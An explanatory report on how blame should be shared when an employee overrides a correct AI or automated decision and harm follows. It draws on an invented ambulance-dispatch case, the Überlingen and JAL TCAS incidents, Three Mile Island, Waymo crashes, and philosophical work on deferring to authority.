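# Who is to blame when an employee overrides a correct AI decision and harm follows

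## The situation and the concepts needed to judge it

Organisations now let AI systems make some decisions while allowing staff to override them. An override is a human act that replaces, reverses or stops a decision the AI has made or is carrying out. Sometimes the AI's decision is right, an employee overrides it, and someone comes to harm. Much of the writing on responsibility for AI deals with the opposite case, in which the AI errs and a person fails to catch the error. When an override leads to harm, one can blame the employee or the senior figure. The senior figure is the person who chose to delegate the decisions to the AI and set the terms on which staff may override it, and could be blamed either for leaving staff too much authority or for automating too much. One can also hold that the mistake was reasonable and that nobody is to blame.

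### The ambulance example

The following case and its figures are invented. The operations chief of an ambulance service assigns an AI system to rate emergency calls by priority. He has compared it with his dispatchers on the same mix of calls, and the AI gave the right priority in 95% of them, while the dispatchers did so in 80%. Some months later, a dispatcher takes a call that the AI rates urgent. After listening to the caller, she thinks the case is less serious and lowers the rating. The ambulance goes to someone else first, and the patient dies. Afterwards, everyone in the building says that the AI would have got it right.

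Four parties had a hand in this.

| Party | What they controlled | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | The priority of this call, as far as the rules and the software allowed | What the caller said and how; the AI's rating; perhaps not its reasons or its record |
| Operations chief | Whether to use the AI, the terms of the override, the training | The 95% and 80% figures; nothing about this call |
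| Shift supervisor | Workload that night; whether a colleague checked downgrades | How busy the room was; who overrode often |
| Developer | What the model learned from; what the dispatcher's screen showed | Where the model tended to fail in testing; little about daily use in this service |

This report leaves open what the dispatcher heard on the line, because much of the judgment about blame depends on it. She may have had private information, meaning facts about the case that the AI lacked, or only a hunch.

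Real services are already close to this. Seattle's fire department put an AI from Corti on all its 911 medical calls in December 2023 without telling the public (Constantin, 2026, *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*). The system has been prompting dispatchers to send some callers with less serious cases to a nurse line, and KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) describes the city council's scrutiny of it. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that a 2019 memo had warned of bias by accent, disability and race, and that the warning was not addressed before the launch. Such a memo makes it harder for a chief to claim ignorance of the risk. A dispatcher who had been shown it would also have had a reason to distrust the AI's rating of a caller with a strong accent.

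The invented figures in the ambulance example make the AI look better than real systems do, or at least make the comparison simpler. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in two Swedish regions, covering 1,245 occasions when more low-priority patients were waiting than there were ambulances. Dispatchers sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient 68.3% of the time when they could see an AI risk score and 62.5% of the time when they couldn't, a difference at the very edge of statistical significance. Random choice would have picked the sickest patient 55.7% of the time. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a model in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac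 arrest. The model recognised 85.0% of arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%, but only 17.8% of the model's alarms were real, against 55.8% of the dispatchers'. Which was better depends on how one weighs missed arrests against ambulances sent needlessly. The ambulance example avoids this complication by stipulating that the AI is more accurate overall.

### Advice, default, binding

The chief could have delegated call priority to the AI in three ways. If the AI's rating is advice, it appears on the screen and the dispatcher sets the priority. If the rating is a default, it takes effect unless the dispatcher changes it. If the rating is binding, it takes effect and the dispatcher has no permission to change it, although the software may still let her.

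Her act means something different under each. If the AI's rating was advice, "override" is a loose word for what she did, because setting the priority was her job and the rating was one input. She is then open only to the criticism that any professional faces for weighing evidence badly. The Swedish trial worked this way. Spangler and colleagues found that dispatchers followed the AI's choice in 80.9% of cases, but they were allowed to depart from it after conferring with the nurses who had taken the calls, so the other 19.1% were not acts of disobedience.

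If the AI's decision was only a default, the dispatcher used a power that the chief had given her, presumably for calls on which the AI looked wrong. Her critics have to show that she used it badly, and the chief has to answer for granting it. If the decision was the AI's under a binding delegation, she disobeyed by taking a decision that was no longer hers, and that would be true even if the patient had lived. Disobedience can still be justified. A dispatcher who can hear that the AI has mixed up two callers has an excellent reason to break the rule.

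Researchers classify these arrangements in different ways. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) distinguishes AI as an adviser, as a peer whose agreement with the human helps to settle the matter, and as a decision-maker under human supervision. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) lists twenty grades, ten with a human decision-maker and ten with an AI one. For blame, the number of grades matters less than the distinction between how much work the AI does and who has the final say. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, participants were often happy for the AI to do large parts of a task as long as a person kept authority at the important decision points. An AI could, for example, do nearly all the work of rating calls and have no authority over any of them.

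A single score for how automated a system is can hide whether an employee was allowed to override it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores decision authority at 0 if the human decides, 0.5 if the human approves and 1 if the system decides. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how hard the system is to override and how slowly people detect its failures, and takes the highest of the three scores as the overall level. On the natural reading of that scale, a default with an easy override and a binding delegation both score 1, because the system decides in each case. That may be sensible for estimating the risk of unchecked harm, but it hides the difference between a dispatcher who used her discretion and one who broke a rule.

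In practice, it can be unclear to staff how free they are to depart from the AI's rating. A policy may describe the rating as advice while managers mark staff down for each departure from it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) propose that the duties of a role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a chief instructs a dispatcher to trust the AI and also to use her own judgement, the dispatcher's duties are unclear and probably conflict.

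### Cause, blame, accountability, liability

"Who was responsible for the death?" combines several questions. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish between being a cause of an event, having duties attached to a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible.

A but-for cause is an event without which the harm would not have happened. If an ambulance sent at the AI's priority would have saved the patient, the downgrade was a but-for cause of the death. Whether the chief's delegation was also a but-for cause depends on which alternative it is compared with. The patient would have lived if the chief had made the AI's rating binding and locked the controls. But if the chief had never bought the AI, the same dispatcher would presumably have given the call the same low priority, and the patient would have died anyway.

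The but-for test is also known to miss some causes. If the supervisor would have lowered the rating anyway, the death would have happened without the dispatcher's downgrade, so the downgrade would not count as a cause under the test. Porter and colleagues prefer to ask whether an act was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. The downgrade meets that standard whatever the supervisor would have done.

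Blame is the judgement that a person did wrong and deserves criticism for it. A person can cause harm without being to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that they deserve blame.

Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for a decision or a system, and a person can owe it without having done anything wrong. The chief owes the family an explanation of why the service lets dispatchers lower the AI's ratings, even if allowing it was wise. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for deciding how much an AI agent may do alone, puts accountability on the organisation once it has delegated authority itself. (Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for being open to resentment and punishment, which is closer to blame.)

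Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and courts have their own tests for it. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was not careless, so if a court found the ambulance service liable, that would not show that the chief had done wrong.

The AI is not on the list of those to blame. Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be legally responsible, because no legal system treats them as legal persons, and cannot be morally responsible, because they cannot choose to act otherwise. They conclude that talk of transferring moral duties to a machine is illegitimate. The chief can therefore hand over the rating of calls, but he keeps his duty to see that the service rates them well.

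### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action and must have been aware of the right things when acting. A minority treat awareness as part of control, because they think someone who does not know what she is doing is not really in control of it, but the same facts matter on either view.

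The dispatcher seems to satisfy the control condition, because she could have left the rating alone. She would have had less control if the supervisor had told dispatchers to keep ambulances free whatever the consequences, or if she had four other callers waiting. The chief had no control over the call but had complete control over the terms of the override.

Knowledge is harder to judge, and the encyclopedia entry divides it into awareness of the action, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The dispatcher knew that she was lowering a priority and that she could have let it stand. Whether she was sufficiently aware of the consequences depends on the standard applied. Some philosophers require a belief that this particular kind of harm might follow, others accept a general belief that someone might come to harm, and many require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable.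 She knew, as every dispatcher does, that a rating set too low can kill, but she believed that this patient was not very ill.

She probably also believed that she was doing the right thing by freeing an ambulance for someone who needed it more. On one view, she is therefore not to blame, because people are blameworthy only if they believe they are doing wrong. The standard reply is that people can be to blame for their ignorance. In the entry's example, John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch, and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. If he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say his ignorance does not fully excuse him.

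The dispatcher's blame may depend on an earlier failing, such as skipping a session weeks before where the chief presented the accuracy figures. If he never presented them, he is largely responsible for her ignorance. Some philosophers also ask whether the earlier failing was itself committed knowingly. If blame always required that, very few people would be to blame for anything they did in ignorance.

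Philosophers also disagree about whether the death adds to the blame at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record Michael Zimmerman's view that consequences, even foreseen ones, add nothing to the blame a person incurs by deciding to do wrong. If he is right, a colleague who made the same downgrade for the same reasons, but whose patient recovered, is equally to blame.

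*Don't blame me* (2026) applies the two conditions to people who oversee AI systems. They need to understand the situation and the AI's strengths and limits, and to have a real chance to prevent a bad outcome. They also need to know where their responsibility ends, partly so that nobody can make scapegoats of them. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a scapegoat a moral crumple zone, a human operator who absorbs the blame when a larger automated system fails. Since the AI did not fail, the term fits the dispatcher only if the "system" includes the training, the staffing and the override.

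### Two senses of "correct"

In the sense that matters to the family, a decision is correct if it would have avoided the harm. The evidence at the time can favour a different decision. The AI might have been correct by luck, rating the call urgent because it misheard a word, and the dispatcher might have been wrong even though she sensibly weighed everything available to her. We cannot tell from the 95% and 80% figures which decision the evidence favoured on this call, because they do not give the AI's record on calls where it and a dispatcher disagree.

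One of the two claims in "The AI would have got it right" is that its rating matched the patient's actual need. People can check this afterwards, but they have to choose a measure of need. The Swedish trial used a score computed from the first vital signs that the ambulance crew recorded. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* used the crew's first assessment of the patient. Both measures rely on information that nobody had during the call.

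The other claim is that acting on the rating would have prevented the death, which concerns events that never happened. This claim can remain uncertain even when the AI was right. In the Copenhagen trial, Blomberg and colleagues found that dispatchers did not recognise 22 of the 318 confirmed cardiac arrests for which they received the model's alert. The model was right about all 22 patients. It is unknown how many of them would have survived if the dispatchers had heeded the alert, because the trial's outcomes were recognition of the arrest and instructions for resuscitation.

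Spangler and colleagues also estimated what would have happened had dispatchers always followed the AI: the first ambulance would have gone to the sickest patient in 72.2% of cases instead of 68.3%. They had scores for both the patients who went first and those who waited, so they had to assume only that the ranking would have been the same had the ambulances gone in the other order. That is plausible but not certain, because crews examined the waiting patients later, when some may have become worse. The estimate is also an average over 660 occasions, calculated after the trial. Judging a single patient's death requires evidence about the cause of death, where the nearest free ambulance was, and what treatment could have achieved in the minutes gained.

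Suppose that such evidence exists and that following the AI's rating would have saved the patient. The facts still give grounds to fault the chief for automating too little or too much. A binding rating would have prevented this death, which suggests that he left his dispatchers too much authority. But if the AI did so much of the rating that they lacked the practice to know when to doubt it, he had automated too much. The arrangement may also have been sound. If the AI is right in 95% of calls, dispatchers have the override for the other 5%, and they will sometimes use it when the AI is right.

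## Recorded cases in which people overrode or misdirected a correct machine

People have overridden or misdirected machines that were right, and investigators have reconstructed some of these events almost second by second. Most of the machines were far simpler than the AI in the ambulance example. The collision-avoidance system in two aviation cases and the emergency cooling at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant followed fixed rules that engineers had written. Only two cases concern AI, and both involve Waymo's self-driving cars. The cases with simpler machines are still useful for thinking about blame because it is easier to establish that the machine was right.

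### The Japan Airlines near miss, 2001

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works on board each aircraft without help from the ground. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, projects their paths and recalculates the time until the closest approach every second. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, a crew at cruising altitude hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the projected closest approach and a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "climb, climb", about 35 seconds before it. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who does the opposite of the advisory is therefore likely to climb or descend with the other aircraft. At the time of both accidents, controllers on the ground learned of an advisory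 only if a pilot reported it by radio.

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing towards 39,000 feet after leaving Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller, who had ten other flights to handle, meant to tell Flight 958 to descend but mixed up the flights and told Flight 907 instead. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, issued a climb advisory to Flight 907 and a descend advisory to Flight 958. Both aircraft descended because the captain of Flight 907 followed the controller's instruction and the crew of Flight 958 followed the TCAS advisory.

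The trainee then told Flight 958 to turn, but the message did not get through. His supervisor ordered "Japan Airlines 957", a flight that did not exist, to climb. The 747's crew saw the other aircraft and dodged it, passing about 135 metres away. The manoeuvre threw passengers and drinks carts against the ceiling and injured 100 people, nine of them seriously.

TCAS worked correctly on both aircraft, and its instructions would have sent them in opposite directions. It was much less clear to the Japanese authorities who was to blame. Police suspected the trainee controller, the supervisor and the captain of professional negligence, but prosecutors charged only the two controllers. Their lawyer responded that the pilots were responsible. In March 2006 the Tokyo District Court acquitted the controllers, holding that the trainee could not have foreseen the accident and that the mix-up of flight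 numbers had not caused it. The presiding judge thought it unsuitable to prosecute controllers or pilots in such a case.

An appeal court reversed the acquittals in April 2008 and sentenced the trainee to 12 months in prison and the supervisor to 18 months, with both sentences suspended for three years. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in October 2010. A conviction for negligence requires a causal link, so the higher courts evidently disagreed with the trial court about what caused the near miss. The captain, the only person who overrode the machine, never stood trial.

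### The Überlingen collision, 2002

Seventeen months after the near miss, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 from Moscow and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died, 52 of them children. The two aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, controlled that airspace from Zurich.

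The sequence comes from the BFU's report and from the timeline that the BFU appended to it.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS on both aircraft announces traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 38 to 35 | The Tupolev begins to descend (the report and its appendix differ slightly on the moment) |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing, whose captain complies within seconds |
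| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb"; the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| About 20 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is ahead to the right; it is ahead to the left |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
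| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev, and the copilot again repeats the advice |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The crew, not the controller, overrode TCAS, by continuing a descent they had just begun. When the controller gave his first order, TCAS had not yet issued an advisory, and he never learned that it later did. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first. His second order also cut short the only discussion in the cockpit about which instruction to follow. The copilot, who questioned the descent twice, had no official function on that flight.

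The evidence that TCAS was right is unusually good. TCAS specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, ran three simulations and found that the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. However, the installed version coped badly with a crew that disobeyed. Engineers had foreseen this problem and prepared a modification before the accident, but it was not yet in service. When the specialists tested it, they found that TCAS would have reversed its first advice once the Tupolev's crew went the wrong way, and the aircraft would have missed each other as long as the Boeing's crew responded.

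#### What the crew had learned about TCAS

The rules were unclear about whether a pilot had to follow a TCAS advisory over a controller's order. Procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority", but another ICAO document warned that they must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. European guidance from 1998 recommended following TCAS when it conflicted with a controller. The manufacturer's guide, from which the Tupolev's crew had trained, called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots not to delay their response to it.

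The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and only recommended climbing after a "climb" advisory, but it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. On the most natural reading, the crew did not have to climb but was not allowed to descend. That distinction is hard to draw in a few seconds at night, particularly when a controller is ordering a quick descent.

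The pilots were experienced, but they had barely used TCAS. Russia did not require it, so the airline had it only on aircraft flying certain foreign routes. In the first half of 2002, the commander had made 12 such flights and the instructor had made four. Neither had ever received a real advisory, and the airline had no simulator on which they could practise responding to one. The BFU still listed their descent against the advisory as an immediate cause of the accident. It also listed the rules on TCAS, which it called incomplete and partly contradictory, as a systemic cause.

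#### The control room in Zurich

Skyguide had scheduled two controllers and two assistants that night. About 20 minutes before the collision, one controller went to rest in a lounge out of earshot, and an assistant left ten minutes later. Management had known of this practice and tolerated it for years. The remaining controller was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen airport while the other two aircraft converged, so he had to move between two workstations with separate radio frequencies.

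Technicians were changing the radar system at the same time. Their work had disabled a visual alert that would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not realise it was missing. An audible alert still worked, but it sounded only 32 seconds before the collision and nobody in the room noticed it. The main telephone lines were also off and the backup system had a fault, so he spent time on failed calls to Friedrichshafen. German controllers in Karlsruhe, whose own alert had gone off, tried eleven times to phone Zurich but could not get through.

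The BFU faulted the controller as well as these conditions. He ordered the descent at least a minute too late to keep the required separation. The BFU thought that he could in general have handled three aircraft safely, and he had thought so too, which is why he did not call his colleague back. Neither of them had read the written instructions about the maintenance, but the BFU gave that little weight because the instructions did not explain which equipment would stop working. A manager and a system specialist were on hand to help, but nobody had told the controller what they were there to do.

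#### Who was to blame

German law forbids the BFU to assign blame. Its report lists the controller's late order and the crew's descent against the advisory as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules and Skyguide's management of night staffing as systemic ones. Journalists drew different conclusions from it. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* put the two human errors first, while FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party.

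Three of the states involved asked the BFU to publish their disagreements, which appear in the report's appendices. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, objected that the findings could make individuals look at fault when their working environment had "conspired against them". It wanted the BFU to say more about Skyguide's failure to assess the risks of that night and about poor teamwork in the Tupolev's cockpit before the first warning.

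Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not have followed TCAS, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them that the other aircraft was above them. The BFU's altitude data weaken this argument considerably. The Tupolev was still close to 36,000 feet when the first "climb" advisory came, and the aircraft passed 35,500 feet nearly 20 seconds later. Russia's point about the misleading traffic information is better, but it helps explain only why the crew kept descending, not why they started. Russia also held that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, since they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller ordering the Tupolev to descend. To do so, they would have had to override TCAS themselves, using information that their unit lacked. The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly.

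Switzerland wanted the BFU to add a third immediate cause, that the Tupolev's crew had descended below 35,000 feet, the level the controller had told them to descend to. They passed through it at about 1,900 feet a minute. Each of the three statements would have moved some of the fault away from the state that made it.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004) records that, on the day the report came out, the Swiss government apologised to Russia and accepted that people in Switzerland had made errors. Skyguide at first blamed the Russian pilot but later accepted full responsibility.

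In February 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev held the controller personally responsible and killed him at his home. A Swiss prosecutor later charged eight Skyguide employees with manslaughter. In September 2007 the court convicted four managers, giving three of them suspended prison terms and the fourth a fine, and acquitted the other four. The Japanese courts instead convicted the controllers who had spoken on the radio, but the facts were also different. Skyguide's managers had tolerated a staffing practice that left one controller alone, while the Japanese trainee had a supervisor beside him who also got a flight number wrong.

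### The rule change of November 2003

In July 2002, the month of the Überlingen collision, Japan's accident investigators published their report on the near miss. They called on ICAO to make clear that TCAS advisories always take precedence over a controller's instructions. On 1 October, the BFU similarly recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow an advisory whatever a controller had ordered before, during or after it, unless complying would be too dangerous. ICAO accepted the recommendations and amended its rules in November 2003.

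Now that the rules rank TCAS above the controller, a pilot who obeys the controller against TCAS can no longer plead that the rules conflicted. Much of the fault for the earlier conflict lay with the bodies that had introduced TCAS without making clear whether it outranked the controller. Pilots may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, but they no longer have to decide, with half a minute left, whether to trust TCAS or the controller.

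The rule exists because TCAS gives two crews complementary instructions, so one crew's override can make the other crew's obedience fatal. The ambulance service's AI rates each call separately. A wrong downgrade can kill the patient on that call, but it does not make the AI's rating of the next caller wrong. An operations chief who cites aviation in favour of binding ratings would therefore need a further argument, based on accuracy or the harm caused by delay.

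The amended rule did not satisfy the BFU, which in May 2004 asked ICAO to make its documents uniform and unambiguous and to develop a link that would automatically send advisories to controllers. With such a link, a controller would at least have known that his order contradicted the advisory.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, equipment failures at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down the reactor, and a relief valve that had opened to release pressure failed to close. Cooling water drained through the open valve. When the pressure fell below a set limit, conventional automation started pumps that inject water at high pressure.

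The operators cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the core melted. A gauge showed a high water level in one part of the system, the pressuriser, which they had been trained to avoid filling completely. The gauge was probably accurate, but it was a poor guide to how much water was in the reactor itself. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and over a third of the coolant system's capacity escaped in the first 100 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert.

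The reactor was losing water, and the pumps were correctly replacing it. Three Mile Island Alert concludes that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the pumps on. It would also have stayed minor if the valve had closed as designed, or if the operators had noticed the leak and shut a backup valve. Cutting the flow and the faulty valve were therefore both but-for causes of the serious accident.

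The Kemeny Commission (1979), which President Carter appointed to investigate, found in its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident by taking improper actions and failing to take correct ones. They should have recognised from the falling pressure and steady coolant temperature that they were losing coolant, but they did not recognise their mistake for more than four hours. In the same finding, the commission called their training deficient and said that it had left them unprepared.

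The control room made the operators' task harder. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The light for the relief valve seemed to rule out the actual fault, but it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, shared responsibility for the training with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Time's *Energy*, an article on the Kemeny Commission's report, relates that the company's programme had met the regulator's standards, which the Kemeny Commission judged "shallow". The regulator nevertheless proposed to fine the company $155,000 for safety violations, the most the law allowed. An operator who had passed the required training could reasonably have believed that he knew how to read his instruments. That defence is weaker for the company and weaker still for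 the regulator, because they decided what he would learn.

### Waymo, 2018

In October 2018 a Waymo test vehicle was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, with a test driver at the wheel. A car to the left moved abruptly towards the Waymo's lane. The driver took control and steered quickly into the lane on the right. He had not seen a motorcyclist who had just moved into that lane to overtake, and the collision injured the motorcyclist.

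Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*, a post by the company's chief executive, claims that the software would have avoided the crash. The system was tracking both the car and the motorcycle, and in Waymo's simulation it slowed down and shifted slightly within its lane. This is the clearest recorded case of a person overriding an AI and someone being hurt, but it also has the weakest evidence that the AI was right.

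A simulation can use the vehicle's recorded sensor data to show what the software would have done next. The data cannot show how the other driver would then have behaved, so Waymo had to assume or model that. Waymo also had an obvious interest in the result, and it argues in the same post that self-driving vehicles can prevent this type of accident. The simulation's result is quite plausible, since slowing down in lane is a mild response and the software had a view in every direction. But it is Waymo's finding about its own product, and no analysis like Eurocontrol's of Überlingen supports it.

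Waymo said that the driver had reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision, that his response had contributed to another one, and that people often have to make split-second decisions "with insufficient context". It apologised for the injury and did not call him careless. Waymo employed its test drivers to take over when they saw danger, so intervening was part of his job. If he can be faulted, it is for changing lanes without knowing what was beside him. But the company had given him the job of supervising a system that could detect more than he could.

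### Waymo in Austin, 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board based on video evidence, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

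The bus's cameras show that stopping was right and that the agent's answer was wrong. But the agent did not override anything in the sense that the dispatcher did. The software had stopped without a confident identification of the scene and had requested help. The industry definition that the NTSB cites describes remote assistance as information or advice to the vehicle. Here a human gave the advice and the machine acted on it, which reverses the usual arrangement. Blaming the agent alone would leave out whoever decided that a single "No" was enough to send a car past extended stop arms.

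The software's record also suggests that this was not only a human failure. The Austin school district had reported several incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. The federal road safety regulator opened an evaluation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. The January incident happened after that recall, and the district reported another one two days later. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off. As of its 3 March 2026 release, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. The release did not report what the agent could see or how long the agent had to answer.

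### How the cases compare with the ambulance example

In all of these cases, the person who acted last had less information than an investigator had afterwards, and usually less than the machine had at the time. Someone else had already shaped the decision by writing the rules, setting the training or designing the screen. The ambulance example shares these features but differs from each case in ways that matter for blame.

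The Tupolev crew's case is the closest to the dispatcher's, because they heard the machine's advice and went against it. But they were obeying a controller whose orders normally bound them, and the Japanese captain was also following an order. If the dispatcher lowers the rating on her own judgement, she has no controller to share the blame with. She also has more experience with her machine, having seen many of the AI's ratings after some months, whereas neither Tupolev pilot had ever received a real advisory.

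At Three Mile Island, the operators had hours to correct their mistake and instruments that could have revealed it. The dispatcher may learn nothing more about the patient until the ambulance arrives, but her mistake concerns one call, and she need not understand a whole plant to avoid it. The Waymo test driver had to act within moments and may not have known what the software was about to do. The dispatcher can see the AI's rating before she changes it, so she knows she is disagreeing with it. The remote agent in Austin was answering a question and may not have known that the car would rely on the answer alone.

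Investigators could show that TCAS and the cooling pumps were right because the relevant facts were altitudes, speeds and water. It is harder to establish whether a faster ambulance would have saved a particular patient. The simulation in the 2018 Waymo case shows that confidence drops quickly when what would otherwise have happened depends on how other people would have acted.

These cases don't show how often people are wrong to override a machine. Investigators study accidents, but when a pilot or dispatcher prevents one by overriding a machine, there may be no record of it.

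## The view that the employee is to blame, and the view that the mistake is excusable

Nobody ordered the dispatcher to go against the machine, unlike the Tupolev's crew, who were following the Zurich controller's order. She could have left the AI's rating alone without any disadvantage to herself. If she had also attended the chief's presentation of the accuracy figures, she knew that the AI's judgement was better on average than her own, and she overrode it at the patient's risk. People would blame a junior doctor who set aside a consultant's diagnosis in the same circumstances. It isn't obvious why the dispatcher should be blamed less because she overrode a computer.

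### Raz and Zagzebski on deferring to a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the theory of authority that best supports this criticism. He held that the normal way to justify one person's authority over another is to show that the second person would better follow the reasons that already apply to him by obeying the authority's directives than by using his own judgement. The directive then replaces his own reasons on the matter, rather than being weighed alongside them. In one of Raz's examples, two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute. The arbitrator's job is to weigh the reasons on both sides, so neither person can later cite those reasons to justify ignoring the decision.

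Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of knowledge, extended the argument from action to belief. McMyler quotes her definition of a preemptive reason as one that "replaces other reasons the subject has". On Raz's account, the dispatcher could privately think the AI wrong as long as she left its rating in place, but on Zagzebski's she should not even have believed that the patient was only mildly ill. The dispatcher's best excuse is that she sincerely believed this, and that excuse is much weaker if the belief was unreasonable.

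Both versions rely on what philosophers call the track-record argument. A dispatcher who always follows the AI will be right in 95% of calls, against 80% for one who relies on her own judgement. If she follows the AI in a random half of calls and her own judgement in the rest, she will be right in 87.5%. Following the AI only some of the time therefore makes her less accurate than always following it, unless she can pick out the calls it gets wrong. We can't tell from these overall figures whether she can.

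Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. The condition helps a dispatcher whose chief kept the accuracy figures to himself, because she had no good way of knowing that she ought to defer.

Raz also distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong even if it is off by very little. An error of thousands may go unnoticed unless someone redoes the sum. He left open whether an authority binds people when it is clearly wrong. If it doesn't, a dispatcher can override an AI that has mixed up two callers without first working out the right priority herself, because she can spot that error without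 being better than the AI at judging priority.

### Whether an AI can have this authority

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that people do not gain authority over others just because those others would act more as they have reason to by following their directions. A neighbour who is better with money does not gain the right to direct other people's spending, even if they are foolish to ignore her. Likewise, the AI's accuracy may make overriding it unwise, but any duty to obey it must come from the chief.

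Raz's argument therefore counts against the dispatcher only if the chief made the rating binding. If the rating was a default, a dispatcher who overrides it on her honest judgement is following his directive. Her critic then has to rely on Zagzebski's version instead and argue that she formed her judgement badly.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, tests that version directly. Lange accepts that some AI systems could count as authorities on what to believe, because such authority plausibly depends on being reliable and better placed to know. But he rejects the view that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons, and thinks that three familiar objections to such deference become stronger when the authority is an AI:

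- An authority may not have considered everything the user knows. An AI's good record can lead users to assume that it has.
- People can become trapped in deference to a bad authority. A human expert who is going wrong may hesitate or contradict himself, whereas an AI often gives no such sign.
- Users give up their own reasons and may get none in return, since many systems supply only an output.

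Lange proposes instead that users defer to the AI by default. They would withhold deference only if the question lies outside the domain in which the AI has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees with the AI, or they have independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange offers this view as an alternative to replacing one's reasons, but a dispatcher with no special grounds should do the same thing under either view. Her disagreement with the AI is not itself one of Lange's grounds, because she is not a comparably reliable authority. *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, by Hexsel, defends a position close to Lange's, a limited form of Zagzebski's view on which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a narrow range of cases. The philosophical views therefore differ less over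 the ambulance example than they seem to.

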